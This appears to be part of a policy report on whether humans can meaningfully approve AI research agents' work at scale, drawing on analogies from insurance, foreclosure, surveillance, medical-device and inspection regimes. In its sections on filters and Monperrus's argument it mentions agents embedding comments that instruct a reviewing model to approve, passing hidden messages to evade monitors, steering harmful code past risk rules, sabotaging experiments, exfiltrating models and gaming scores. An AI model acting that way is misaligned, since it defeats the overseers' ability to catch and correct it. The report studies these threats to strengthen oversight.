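*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) combines several of these findings into the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". It starts from what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983. The more work a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. An agent's supervisor also has to follow a large volume of fast, technical output, tires of approving it and starts to rely on shortcuts.

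They then describe a feedback loop. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign of good work and train later models on it. If tired people approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, this training could unintentionally produce more of them, making careful review even harder.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Research on other automated systems supports the irony of automation, and the permission-prompt data are consistent with approval fatigue. The claim that overseeing agents reduces a person's skill is inferred from studies of people who use AI to write or learn, not people who supervise it. Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop as a possibility and do not measure it. Their evidence on coding agents also draws on the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, and Passi is an author of both papers.

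One objection they consider is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns something to read, while an agent asks its user to approve an action in a plan that is still running, and that agents are improving too fast for users to catch up. The first point is persuasive, but the second is weaker because experienced Claude Code users have already changed how they supervise it. It is unknown whether the new approach catches more mistakes.

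### Remedies

The most obvious remedy is to ask for approval less often. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, only 0.8% of sampled agent actions appeared irreversible. If the example program asked about that share of its 15,000 daily actions, reviewers would receive 120 requests a day. At ten minutes each, these would take 20 of their 120 hours. However, Claude classified the actions, and an irreversible action isn't the same as a harmful one. For example, a poor change to a training recipe is easy to reverse until somebody trains a large model with it.

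Showing people fewer prompts may not be enough to make them attentive. Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage more when a request contains a real choice, but users weren't randomly assigned to see plans or commands, so the difference in rates may have another cause.

There is better evidence for planted test cases. In 2007, Wolfe's group found that people missed fewer rare targets after short bursts of searches in which targets were frequent and they were told whether they were right. People who have just seen many targets may also raise more false alarms, so reviewers would probably refuse more harmless changes under this method.

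Planting flawed changes would also let the program estimate how often reviewers catch flaws, which it can't do from approval records. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes giving reviewers proposals with material errors and having the system block the action if they approve. At an hour per review, one planted change a day would use one of the 30 hours that the example program's reviewers have left after reading all 90 kept changes. If they had caught 15 of the 30 planted changes after 30 days, the program could estimate their true catch rate at between 30% and 70%, which is imprecise but far better than no estimate. The estimate would apply only to the kinds of flaw that somebody thought to plant, and an agent that deliberately hid something might produce a different kind.

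Rotation and enforced breaks are mostly proposals so far. Mitchell and colleagues recommend both but did not test them with people who oversee agents. Anthony Vance and colleagues provide some indirect support. They used brain imaging and eye tracking to follow people's attention to security warnings over a working week. Attention fell with repetition and partly recovered overnight, and changing how the warnings looked slowed the decline. Rotation has a drawback in research, because someone who has read the last 50 changes to a training recipe can judge the next one much better than someone who arrived that morning.

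Adding a second approver may improve safety less than expected. In a simulator study by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, two-person crews made automation-bias errors as often as individuals did. Training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow a wrong instruction, but no less likely to miss a problem the automation hadn't flagged. An approver who misses an agent's hidden mistake is making the second kind of error.

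Making approval harder to give without reading has worked in at least one setting. In a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, some dialog boxes temporarily prevented people from continuing and directed them to the important text. After many repetitions, people who saw these boxes were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as those who saw ordinary ones. Reviewers of kept changes might be required to predict a change's effect before seeing its score. Mitchell and colleagues make a similar suggestion, that people record their own view before they see the agent's, but they warn that users tend to dislike systems that reduce overreliance. Predicting effects would also take extra time, and a research program that requires approval of every experiment has no time to spare.

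## Case records from other approval systems under heavy volume

Insurers, lenders, intelligence agencies and regulators have all required a person to approve each case, and then faced more cases than their approvers could examine. At one insurer and one mortgage company, staff kept signing every case but stopped examining them. For foreign surveillance and AI-enabled medical devices, Congress replaced many individual approvals with approval of a whole program or a set of limits. Individual approval has survived heavy volume in a few places, where the criteria are very simple or there are many approvers and they work slowly.

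### Cigna's bulk denials

In many US states, a doctor must review a claim and approve the denial before a health insurer can refuse to pay on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At ten minutes per claim, the same denials would have taken about 150 doctors working full-time for both months.

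Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), compares the test a patient received with a list of diagnoses that justify it. If they don't match, the claim goes to one of Cigna's medical directors for denial. Former Cigna doctors said they signed these denials in batches without opening the patient's file. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one told reporters. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared.

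Before PxDx, Cigna had paid many of these claims without looking at them, because a proper denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, often as much as the claim itself. Rising volume therefore did not wear down a careful review. Alan Muney, the doctor who led the system's development, said that reviewing each denial manually would mean hiring many more medical directors. PxDx made denials cheap while keeping the doctor's signature. In 2014, Cigna added a nerve test to the list after estimating that this would produce 17,800 new denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial.

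Cigna disputes this account, saying that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it automatically pays 94% of the claims checked this way, and that patients have already received the treatment. Their doctors can also resubmit a claim with a corrected code. This limits the harm but doesn't show that anyone examined the other 6%. Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* reports that Cigna also said a physician individually reviews the mismatched claims, which arrive no more than 50 at a time. That limit matches the former doctor's description of the batches.

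It is hard to know how many denials were wrong. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so appeals would expose few mistakes. One patient, a doctor, waited seven months for an outside reviewer to decide that his $350 blood test had been necessary. ProPublica later reported that the congresswoman Cathy McMorris Rodgers had cited a reversal rate of about 80% in a letter to Cigna, but that figure was for denials of prior authorization, which is a separate process.

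Patients sued Cigna in California. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its process complied because doctors used the software. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected the idea that an algorithm could make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request, as the patients alleged, cannot even oversee the algorithm.

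He was deciding only whether the lawsuit could continue, so he assumed that most of the patients' allegations were true. He also dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits, but let the patients amend them, and found no evidence that PxDx had processed the claims of three of the six patients. In its answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The two sides were still taking testimony in August 2026. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), they proposed a schedule for arguing until March 2027 about whether the case can become a class action.

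The ruling still matters for the Beijing wording, which leaves "approval" undefined. The judge read a promise of a human decision as requiring more than a human signature, and a court or regulator could read "explicit human approval" the same way.

### Foreclosure affidavits

In about half of US states, a lender must go to court to foreclose on a home. It can usually win without a trial by filing an affidavit, a sworn statement in which someone with personal knowledge of the loan confirms the debt. When millions of borrowers fell behind after 2007, mortgage companies needed enormous numbers of these statements.

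An employee of GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed as many as 10,000 documents a month, or about one a minute in a full-time job. He admitted that he did not read the affidavits in full, did not check that the exhibits were attached and did not sign in front of a notary, although each affidavit recorded that he had. The press called the practice robo-signing, and employees of other large lenders soon gave similar testimony.

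Lawyers for homeowners discovered the robo-signing of foreclosure affidavits by questioning the signers under oath. The best-known testimony came in June 2010 from a small case in Maine, where a retired lawyer had volunteered to help the borrower. By autumn, GMAC had suspended evictions in 23 states and other banks had halted foreclosures. In 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states. The settlement required people who sign affidavits to review the records themselves. A Florida court had already penalized GMAC over false affidavits in 2006, but the practice had continued.

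Federal banking regulators examined about 2,800 foreclosure files and reported in 2011 that the borrowers were seriously behind on their loans, though a small number of the foreclosures should not have gone ahead. A careful signer would therefore also have approved nearly everything, so no one could have detected the problem from GMAC's approval rate.

Neither Cigna nor GMAC could abolish the signature, because state law, court rules or contracts required it, but both could decide how much work went into it. An international rule on AI would put a company in the same position, since treaties are slow to amend while a company can shorten its reviews quickly.

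### Section 702 surveillance

The US government has openly used both individual and program approval for surveillance. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), the government generally needs an individual court order to wiretap someone inside the United States for intelligence purposes. A special court of 11 judges must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. In 2025 this court issued 278 such orders covering an estimated 606 targets, according to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). (ODNI, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, oversees the US intelligence agencies.)

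Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, covers foreigners outside the United States whose messages the government collects with help from American communications companies. Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit certifications describing the kinds of intelligence they want, such as information on terrorism or weapons proliferation, along with rules for choosing targets and handling the data. The court approves the certifications and rules, but analysts choose the targets. In 2025 the court approved certifications in two orders, and there were 349,823 targets under these certifications, up from 291,824 the year before.

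Volume was a large part of the argument for this system. In 2007 Mike McConnell, then director of national intelligence, said an application for a single telephone number took about 200 hours of staff time. He was urging Congress to change the law, so he may have picked a high figure. At that rate, the 2025 targets would have required about 35,000 full-time staff. If the court had issued as many orders per target as it does for individual surveillance, each judge would have had to decide nearly 60 applications every working day. But Congress also had a legal reason, since foreigners abroad have much weaker constitutional protection than people in the United States.

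This is blanket authorization, but with far more conditions than a researcher sets when leaving an agent to run overnight. Each certification lasts at most a year. An analyst must record a written, factual reason for each target, and Justice Department staff later review every targeting decision by the National Security Agency (NSA). The court receives reports of every identified violation and can narrow or end the program.

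The court sometimes refuses approval. In February 2025 it rejected a new certification on drug trafficking because the NSA's and CIA's rules for handling Americans' information were too loose. The government revised the rules and won approval in April. Approving a program can therefore be a real decision, and this refusal changed the rules for every target under that certification. The judges still didn't examine any of those targets before collection began.

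The law behind the program was due to expire in April 2026. Congress extended it twice for short periods, but it has since lapsed. KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) explains that one obstacle was whether agents should need specific court approval to search the collected data for an American's information. A similar requirement had failed in the House in 2024 on a 212–212 tie.

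*Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Section 702 expired in June. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported on 20 November that two senior Democrats were still pushing for renewal. Collection may have continued in the meantime. *Trump Signs 10-Day FISA Fix After House GOP Revolt* (Newsmax, 2026) notes that existing court certifications, which are blanket authorizations, can technically remain in force after the law lapses, although communications companies might challenge them.

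### Approval of limits for medical AI

The maker of a medical device in the United States normally needs a new decision from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. For the most common type of application, the FDA aims to decide within 90 days of review time. That is too slow for software that its maker wants to retrain regularly on new data.

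In December 2022 Congress authorized a way around this, the predetermined change control plan. The maker submits the plan together with the device. If the FDA authorizes both, the maker can carry out the changes in the plan without another submission. Under guidance that the FDA finalized in December 2024, a plan for an AI-enabled device should contain:

- a description of each planned change, including whether it will happen automatically and whether it will apply to every device or only to some
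- a protocol for making the changes, which covers the data, the retraining method, the tests, the scores the new version must reach and how users will receive it
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together

Suppose a program flags possible bleeding in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on scans from new hospitals if the new version catches at least as many bleeds as the old one on a fixed set of test scans and raises no more false alarms. If a retrained version fails the test, the maker can't release it under the plan. The maker has to apply again if it wants the program to detect tumors as well, because that changes what the device is for. It generally also needs new authorization to alter the plan itself.

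An AI research program could use a similar plan. A regulator might allow agents to change the optimizer and the learning-rate schedule, require every kept change to pass a fixed set of tests, and exclude any change to the agents' own permissions. The example program's 90 kept changes a day would then need no individual approval if they stayed within those limits. Setting the limits is much more demanding than approving a week of unspecified changes, because somebody has to decide in advance what the agents may alter and what result would count as a failure.

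This kind of plan is hard to apply to automated research, which is valuable largely because agents find changes nobody planned. A plan specific enough for the FDA would exclude many of those changes, while one that allowed any edit to the training code would exclude very little. The plan also depends on the quality of the tests, which the maker runs itself. A general-purpose language model is harder to test than a program that detects bleeding, which has a narrow purpose and a correct answer for each scan. Research agents have already found ways to score well without making a better model.

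### Where individual approval survived

FISA also includes a case where individual approval became stricter. FBI staff can search some of the messages collected under Section 702 for information about Americans. Since 2024, the law has required each of these searches to have a written justification and advance approval from a supervisor or attorney. The Justice Department must also audit every search within 180 days.

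ODNI counted 57,094 different search terms relating to Americans in the year to November 2023, 5,518 in the following year and 7,413 in the year to November 2025. The law took effect partway through the second year, and some of its requirements were controls the FBI had already adopted, so it doesn't explain the whole fall. ODNI attributes the lower numbers largely to tighter controls and more cautious staff. Individual approval continued here because requests fell to about 20 a day. Even so, the FBI counted 3,486 approved searches through a batch tool, which runs many searches under one justification.

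An approval rule for AI research might also reduce the number of requests, but probably not in the same way. An FBI agent who has to write a justification may decide that a search isn't worth the trouble, but an AI agent can write a persuasive justification for every experiment with almost no effort. A research program would therefore need a quota to get the same effect.

Poultry inspection still requires individual approval at a far higher volume. Federal law requires government inspectors to examine every slaughtered bird, and Americans slaughter more than nine billion chickens a year. Under an older system still in use, an inspector may examine at most 35 birds a minute, or one every 1.7 seconds. Under an optional system introduced in 2014, plant workers remove defective birds first, and one inspector then examines up to 140 a minute.

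That leaves 0.4 seconds per bird, less than Cigna's doctors spent on a claim. But the inspector sees the bird and looks for a short list of visible defects, whereas the Cigna doctors reportedly never saw the patient's file. A very short review can be a real check if the approver looks at the right thing and the criteria are simple enough. Inspectors can't see salmonella, so the government also tests samples for bacteria. A quick look at a training recipe would likewise miss a hidden flaw.

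Inspectors also have power over production. A plant can't legally operate without them, they can stop the line, and speed limits restrict how many birds each one has to judge. In the late 1990s the Agriculture Department tried letting plant workers inspect carcasses while federal inspectors watched. A federal appeals court ruled in 2000 that watching others inspect did not count as government inspection, and the department put inspectors back on the line. Having an outside court that could enforce the rule may have mattered as much as the staffing.

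Patent examination is a closer match for research, because every application is supposed to contain something new. More than 8,000 US examiners handle over half a million applications a year. The patent office accepts a large backlog so that each application can be examined individually, and applicants typically wait about two years for a final decision.

The economists Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman reported in 2017 that patent examiners spend about 19 hours on an average application. They found that when a promotion left examiners with less time per application, they searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents. So even a well-staffed system approves more when reviews get shorter. If reviewers spent 19 hours on each of the 90 changes the example program keeps per day, the program would need 285 reviewers instead of 20.

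### Comparing the cases

| Case | Volume | Time per decision | What happened to individual approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna denials | Over 300,000 in two months | 1.2 seconds | Became nominal, according to former staff; reporters exposed it |
| GMAC affidavits | Up to 10,000 documents a month for one signer | About a minute at most | Became nominal; homeowners' lawyers exposed it |
| Section 702 targets | 349,823 in 2025 | Not published | Congress replaced court approval of targets with yearly program approval |
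| FDA change plans | Any number of changes within a plan | Months for the plan, none for each change | Congress allowed approval of limits in advance |
| FBI searches about Americans | 7,413 in a year | Not published | Survived, with far fewer requests and a full audit |
| Poultry inspection | Over nine billion chickens a year | 0.4 to 1.7 seconds | Survived, with simple criteria, speed limits and power to stop the line |
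| Patent examination | Over half a million applications a year | About 19 hours | Survived, with thousands of examiners and long waits |

At Cigna and GMAC, where approval was nominal, the company that wanted the approvals employed the approvers, and outsiders had no routine way to check how they worked. Poultry inspectors and patent examiners work for the government, so the companies they judge can't tell them to hurry. The FBI's approvers work for the agency that wants the searches, but the Justice Department audits all of them. Companies that review their own agents' research currently resemble Cigna and GMAC in both respects, however good their reviewers are.

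Seven cases can't establish how often individual approval fails under heavy volume, especially since they were chosen for their outcomes. An approval system that works tolerably well attracts little attention, so it is harder to study than a scandal that left court records or leaked spreadsheets. Volume was also never the only pressure. Cigna's clients and GMAC saved money on each case that nobody examined, and the government had wanted broader surveillance powers for reasons other than its workload.

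Most of the decisions were also much more uniform than research changes. Reviewing a claim means checking it against a list, and foreclosure affidavits are much alike. This should have made careful review easier than it would be for code, so the failures at Cigna and GMAC are discouraging. But uniformity also made it tempting to let software or habit decide, and reviewers might stay more attentive when each change is different and interesting. Of the seven systems, only the patent office judges novel technical work case by case, and it takes about two years per case.

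## Sampling and automated screening: what partial review can detect

If people can't examine every experiment, they can examine a random sample, or only the experiments that software flags after reading them all. How well either method works depends on how common faults are and how much harm a fault does before anyone finds it.

### The chance that a sample finds a fault

Suppose a share p of all steps contain a fault and reviewers examine n steps at random. Each step has a 1 − p chance of being sound, so the chance that all n are sound is (1 − p)^n. Therefore:

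chance of finding at least one fault = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 5% of steps are faulty, reviewing 90 steps gives a 99% chance of finding at least one fault. If 25% are faulty, reviewing 17 is enough. These numbers barely depend on how many steps there are, which makes sampling attractive for a program that runs thousands of experiments a day.

The formula assumes that reviewers recognize every fault they see. If they notice only half, the effective fault rate halves, and reaching the same 99% chance of detection takes 182 reviews instead of 90, or 35 instead of 17 at the higher fault rate.

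Sampling is much worse at catching a single harmful experiment. The example program's reviewers can examine 720 of the day's 3,000 experiments, so the harmful one has a 24% chance of being in the sample. If reviewers recognize half of the harmful experiments they examine, they have a 12% chance of catching it. A clean sample is also weak evidence that the rest is clean. Even if ten of the 3,000 experiments were harmful, the sample would include none of them about 6% of the time.

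Now suppose one harmful experiment runs every day for 30 days. The reviewers have a 98% chance of catching at least one, but on average they catch fewer than four of the 30. They almost certainly learn that the program has a problem, after most of the harm has happened. The average number of faults that occur up to and including the first one caught is:

1 ÷ (share of steps reviewed × share of faults noticed)

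For the example program this is 1 ÷ (0.24 × 0.5), or about eight. Sampling therefore suits a fault only if the program could withstand about eight occurrences and undo the damage. It works well for an agent that keeps leaking test data into training, because after the first discovery people can search the logs for other cases and retest the affected changes. It is a poor fit for an agent that copies a model to an outside server, since nobody can reverse even the first copy.

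### Choosing steps by risk

Reviewers can see more of the harmful experiments by prioritizing those that look dangerous. Suppose 300 of the day's experiments touch data loading, evaluation code or network access, and these include 80% of the harmful ones. Reviewing all 300 takes 50 hours, and the other 70 hours cover 420 of the remaining 2,700. A harmful experiment then has an 83% chance of being reviewed, compared with 24% under random sampling.

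This depends on the risk rule being right. If an agent learned to keep harmful code out of the three listed categories, only 16% of its harmful experiments would reach a reviewer, fewer than under random selection. Random reviews protect against this. They are also the only reviews that show how common faults are overall, because experiments chosen for their risk don't represent the rest.

### Comprehension audits

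Bodkin and colleagues propose auditing a sample of the research to test whether people understand it. In these comprehension audits, the people responsible for a piece of AI-assisted work must explain it to independent auditors. The auditors can choose a "contribution" at random, for its importance, or because records suggest that nobody read the work closely. A contribution could be a change to a training recipe or the addition of a dataset, and may consist of hundreds of agent runs.

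The auditors first study the code and records without telling the team. They then call the team to a meeting at short notice, so that nobody has time to learn the material. The meeting resembles a thesis defense and might last up to 90 minutes. Team members may use software to find and display their work, but they must answer without help from AI. For each important aspect of the design, the code and the research process, at least one member must show a thorough understanding. They need less depth on the results, and they don't have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can do that reliably.

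A team passes if it shows acceptable understanding throughout. It gets a conditional pass, with a deadline for improvement, if the gap is in a less critical part. It fails if it doesn't understand something important, and the company must then halt development of the contribution and any release that depends on it, including internal use, until the team has fixed the problem. Repeated failures suspend the whole unit's right to release anything. The team can appeal, but the halt stays in force during the appeal.

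Sampling is better for checking whether a team understands agents' contributions than for finding harmful experiments, because a loss of understanding probably affects many contributions at once and people can usually repair it by studying the work. But passing this check doesn't show that a contribution is safe, since a team can understand a design well and still miss a flaw that an agent has hidden in it.

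Nobody has yet tried the method at a leading AI company. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take two auditors three months and about 1,000 hours, or roughly 45 hours per audit. That is about 9% of the time the example program's reviewers work in 90 days.

#### Whether failures are independent

Bodkin and colleagues use the same detection formula to set the number of audits, and they assume that failures are independent across contributions. This is unlikely to be true, because a team that has stopped reading its agents' code will probably fail on everything it produces.

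The clustering of failures doesn't matter if auditors draw each contribution at random from the whole company. When 25% of contributions would fail, each draw has a 25% chance of finding one, however the failures are distributed. Clustering matters a lot if auditors examine several contributions from the same team, which is tempting because they have to learn each team's systems first. Suppose a quarter of the teams would fail every audit and the rest would pass every one. Auditors have a 99% chance of finding a failure if they spread 17 audits over 17 teams, but only a 68% chance if they concentrate them on four.

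Bodkin and colleagues suggest spreading part of the sample across the company's units. This largely solves the problem, but it can still miss small teams with important jobs. If one failing team produces 5% of all contributions, 17 random audits have only a 58% chance of including any of its work. If that team maintains the software that monitors agents, the auditors should select it deliberately.

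The auditors' mistakes may also be correlated, because a lenient auditor is lenient with everyone. In the proposed pilot, two auditors would grade separately, with a target of 90% agreement. This check would reveal a vague grading standard, but it would miss leniency that both auditors share, because they would still agree.

#### Expertise and independence of the auditors

One objection is that few outsiders know enough to judge the work, because most people who understand how the most capable models are trained work for the companies that build them. Bodkin and colleagues reply that companies should embed qualified auditors for months, give them deep access, and train them like new technical employees. The auditors may use AI to prepare, but they must be able to run the meeting from their own understanding. This would help, although Bodkin and colleagues concede that few organizations can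 supply such auditors and that those organizations are new. Auditors who rely on AI to learn a large codebase could also suffer the same loss of understanding they are supposed to detect.

Auditors who depend on the company for income or continued access may also have a reason to pass everyone. Bodkin and colleagues answer that the strongest protection is a mandatory audit by an outside firm that the company can't choose, with a review board to oversee the auditors. This is a good answer, but it requires a law or treaty. For now, they can point to voluntary promises by Anthropic and OpenAI to give independent evaluators employee-like access, but neither promise includes testing what employees understand.

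### Automated review as a filter

Automated review can examine every step and send only the suspicious ones to human reviewers. Its value depends on its miss rate (the share of harmful steps it fails to flag) and its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless steps it flags).

Suppose three of the example program's 3,000 daily experiments are harmful, and a filter has a 20% miss rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. On an average day, it flags 2.4 harmful experiments and about 150 harmless ones. At ten minutes each, these 152 reviews take about 25 of the 120 available hours. About one in 63 flagged experiments is harmful, compared with one in 1,000 overall. The higher rate should help reviewers stay alert, because people miss more targets when targets are rare.

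If reviewers notice half of the harmful experiments they see, 1.8 a day still pass. The filter misses 0.6 a day, and reviewers approve the other 1.2 after the filter flags them. The table compares this filter with random sampling and with a more sensitive filter, on the same assumption about reviewers.

| Method | Human reviews per day | Reviewer hours | Harmful experiments that pass per day |
|---|---|---|---|
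| Random sample of 24% | 720 | 120 | 2.6 |
| Filter with 20% missed, 5% false alarms | 152 | 25 | 1.8 |
| Filter with 5% missed, 20% false alarms | 602 | 100 | 1.6 |

The first filter leaves time for longer reviews. If the reviewers spent all 120 hours on the 152 flagged experiments, they would have 47 minutes for each. But even if they caught every harmful experiment in that group, 18 that the filter missed would still get through in 30 days. More reviewers could reduce that number only if they also read experiments the filter didn't flag.

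Reading unflagged experiments is a slow way to find out how much the filter misses. People could read about 570 of them a day, a fifth of the total, in the 95 hours left over from ten-minute reviews. If they noticed half of the harmful experiments they read, they would find one that the filter missed roughly every 17 days. To measure the filter's miss rate, a research program needs to plant harmful experiments.

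#### Filtering at Anthropic

Anthropic already filters its agents' work in several stages. In August 2026, according to Mint, software blocked about one in 47,000 agent decisions before execution, or more than 21,000 that month. A second system reads the records of agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 of them a week. Further automated review reduces these to about 50 cases for people to review. If people had to read all 100,000 at ten minutes each, Anthropic would need about 560 full-time reviewers.

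Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts the flag rate at one to two records per 1,000. The software must therefore read 50 to 100 million records a week, of which people see at most about one in a million.

These figures describe the workload but not the accuracy of screening. A low block rate, like a high human approval rate, doesn't show how much harm gets through. Misses also compound across stages. If each of two stages forwards 90% of the harmful cases it receives, only 81% reach a person. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

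#### How accurate the filters are

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a retrospective check of the company's automated code reviewer. If the tool had read every code change, it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer product, before they reached users.

The tool would have missed about two thirds of these bugs, but the test was hard because all of them had already got past the company's engineers and whatever checks were in place at the time. Catching a third of them is an improvement on those checks. The tool's catch rate across all bugs could be much higher, because the easy bugs never caused an incident. Anthropic didn't report how many harmless changes the tool would have flagged, and a tool that flagged every change would have caught every bug.

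The automated check in Anthropic's more recent permission-prompt experiment did much better, blocking 89% of the planted commands. But those commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a subtle flaw in a training recipe is probably more like the bugs that caused incidents. In the example program, a filter that caught 89% of harmful experiments would miss about ten in 30 days, while one that caught a third would miss 60.

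Anthropic, which sells its current review tool, reports in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that the share of its pull requests receiving substantive review comments rose from 16% before it introduced the tool to 54% afterwards. The tool evidently finds more to comment on than busy colleagues did, but these figures don't show how many comments were correct or how many defects the tool missed.

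### Monperrus's case against human checking

Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that people should stop routinely reviewing code that agents write. His first main argument is that agents produce code faster than people can read it, so compulsory human review either holds up the work or becomes a formality. In a shorter essay, he gives the rule "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker". His second is that human review gives little assurance, because agent-written code tends to look correct and its errors may only show up in a run of the full test suite or a trace of how data moves through the program. An agent can do both for every change.

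He would have an independent agent review each change, and bring in people only when that agent is uncertain or the change crosses a set risk threshold. His exceptions include high-risk changes, new architectures and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable. A change that helps an AI system improve itself could easily fall under all three exceptions, especially under a treaty. His proposal is therefore closer to an approval rule than his title suggests, at least if the rule covers only the most important steps.

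The first argument, that people can't check everything, is persuasive and agrees with the queueing calculations and the company records. It doesn't show that agents can check well, and for that claim Monperrus relies on existing studies and runs no experiment of his own. Much of his evidence comes from SWE-bench, in which agents repair bugs that somebody has already reported. That is a different task from finding unreported faults. His source for the claim that people rubber-stamp agent-written code dates from 2015, long before coding agents existed.

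#### Shared errors

The strongest reply to Monperrus is that the agent reviewing the code may have the same blind spots as the agent that wrote it. He concedes this where both come from the same family of models. He recommends using several reviewers based on different models, requiring them all to agree before a change goes through, and training them to admit uncertainty.

A second reviewer helps less the more its errors overlap with the first one's. Suppose each misses 20% of harmful experiments, and people examine anything either one flags. The example program produces 90 harmful experiments in 30 days.

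| Overlap between the two reviewers | Share that both miss | Missed in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| None, errors are independent | 4% | About 4 |
| The second misses half of what the first misses | 10% | 9 |
| Complete, both miss the same ones | 20% | 18 |

If the two reviewers' false alarms are independent, adding the second reviewer also nearly doubles the human workload, from 25 hours a day to 49. The example program could handle the extra hours. Measuring the overlap between the reviewers is harder, since two models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text and code.

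Deliberate deception would make the errors overlap more. An agent could write a code comment instructing the reviewing model to approve the change, and Monperrus accepts that no complete defense against this exists. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) also covers agents that evade monitoring by passing hidden messages to each other. A human reviewer would ignore an instruction addressed to a model, but could still be misled if they relied on an AI summary of the code.

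Bodkin and colleagues conclude that there is no reason to accept AI review as a substitute for human understanding until someone proves it adequate. Putting the burden of proof on AI review is sensible, but they hold human review to a lower standard. Nobody has proved that people catch enough either, and in the only direct comparison here, the permission-prompt test, the software did far better.

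### Measuring whether oversight catches defects

Chan and colleagues propose measurements that could help settle this. In an oversight effectiveness retrospective, a company randomly samples AI-generated work, such as pull requests, analyses of experiments or logs from monitoring a training run. For each item, it records the type of human review, how much AI helped with that review, what defects people found, how serious they were and when they were found. The company can then compare defect rates under different types of review and see how many defects were found only after the work was in use.

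A company would have to interpret the comparison carefully, because people tend to review risky changes more closely, and closely reviewed work might therefore contain more defects even if the review is excellent. Randomly assigning changes to different kinds of review would solve this, but would mean deliberately reviewing some of them less. The figures leave out defects that nobody finds. Chan and colleagues also warn that companies may define defects differently, and that existing tests may be better at finding human errors than AI ones.

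Oversight red-teaming avoids that last problem because the testers know the right answer. A company instructs an AI system to sabotage experiments, insert hidden vulnerabilities or manipulate test results inside an isolated copy of its research environment, then counts how many attempts its normal oversight catches. If a filter flagged 90 of 100 planted attempts, its true catch rate for attempts of that kind would probably be between 83% and 94%. For the example program, that range would mean about 5 to 16 missed experiments in 30 days.

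This test can't measure how often an agent would attempt sabotage without instructions, so Chan and colleagues also propose counting real subversion incidents, including failed ones. A company that recorded 12 real incidents and caught 80% of planted ones, for example, could estimate that about 15 real incidents had occurred. The estimate would be too low if real sabotage is harder to spot than planted sabotage, which seems likely.

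Bodkin and colleagues point out that red-teaming of this kind mainly tests automated systems, and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said at what level of its published measures it would slow down. An approval rule could set a minimum catch rate for these tests and for the planted flaws used to test human approvers. Without such a minimum, a company could measure a poor catch rate, publish it and continue as before.

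### Which methods count as explicit human approval

Under the earlier reading of the Beijing statement, approval means an examination that could have ended in refusal. The person approving a step therefore has to decide before it takes effect and know enough about it to recognize a reason to refuse.

| Method | Does it count as approval? |
|---|---|
| People review every experiment before it runs | Yes, if they have time to examine it |
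| People review every kept change before it joins the recipe | Yes for the change, no for the experiment |
| People review a sample and can halt the program | Only for the steps in the sample |
| People sample a batch before releasing all of it | Arguably, for the batch as a whole |
| People approve limits and review the exceptions | Yes, if the limits are specific |
| Software decides which steps people see | Only for the steps people see |
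| Auditors test understanding afterwards | No |

Reviewing a sample of steps is a form of supervision if the reviewers can halt the research. It would satisfy the Rome Declaration's condition that people can monitor and halt the research, but not a requirement for approval, because nobody approves or rejects the steps outside the sample.

Sampling a batch before release comes closer to human approval. Factories often accept or reject a whole shipment after inspecting part of it. The example program could hold each day's 90 kept changes until reviewers had examined nine and then accepted or refused all 90. The reviewers would be making an explicit decision with a real chance of refusal, but this would be a weak safeguard. If five of the 90 changes were faulty, the nine reviewed would include at least one of them only 42% of the time. If only one were faulty, reviewers would examine it 10%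 of the time.

Approving limits in advance, as the FDA does with change plans for medical devices, can count as approving the changes made within them if a person could tell from the limits what kinds of change will follow. "Any learning rate between these two values" meets that test, while "any edit that improves the score" doesn't. If a fixed rule sends every change outside the limits to a person, people have in effect decided about every change. But if a model judges which changes are unusual enough to need a person, the model is approving the rest.

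Comprehension audits come too late to serve as approval, but they are one of the few proposals here that could expose earlier approvals as nominal. Under the scheme of Bodkin and colleagues, the people who directed the work and accepted its results remain responsible for approving it, and the audit tests whether they understood what they accepted.

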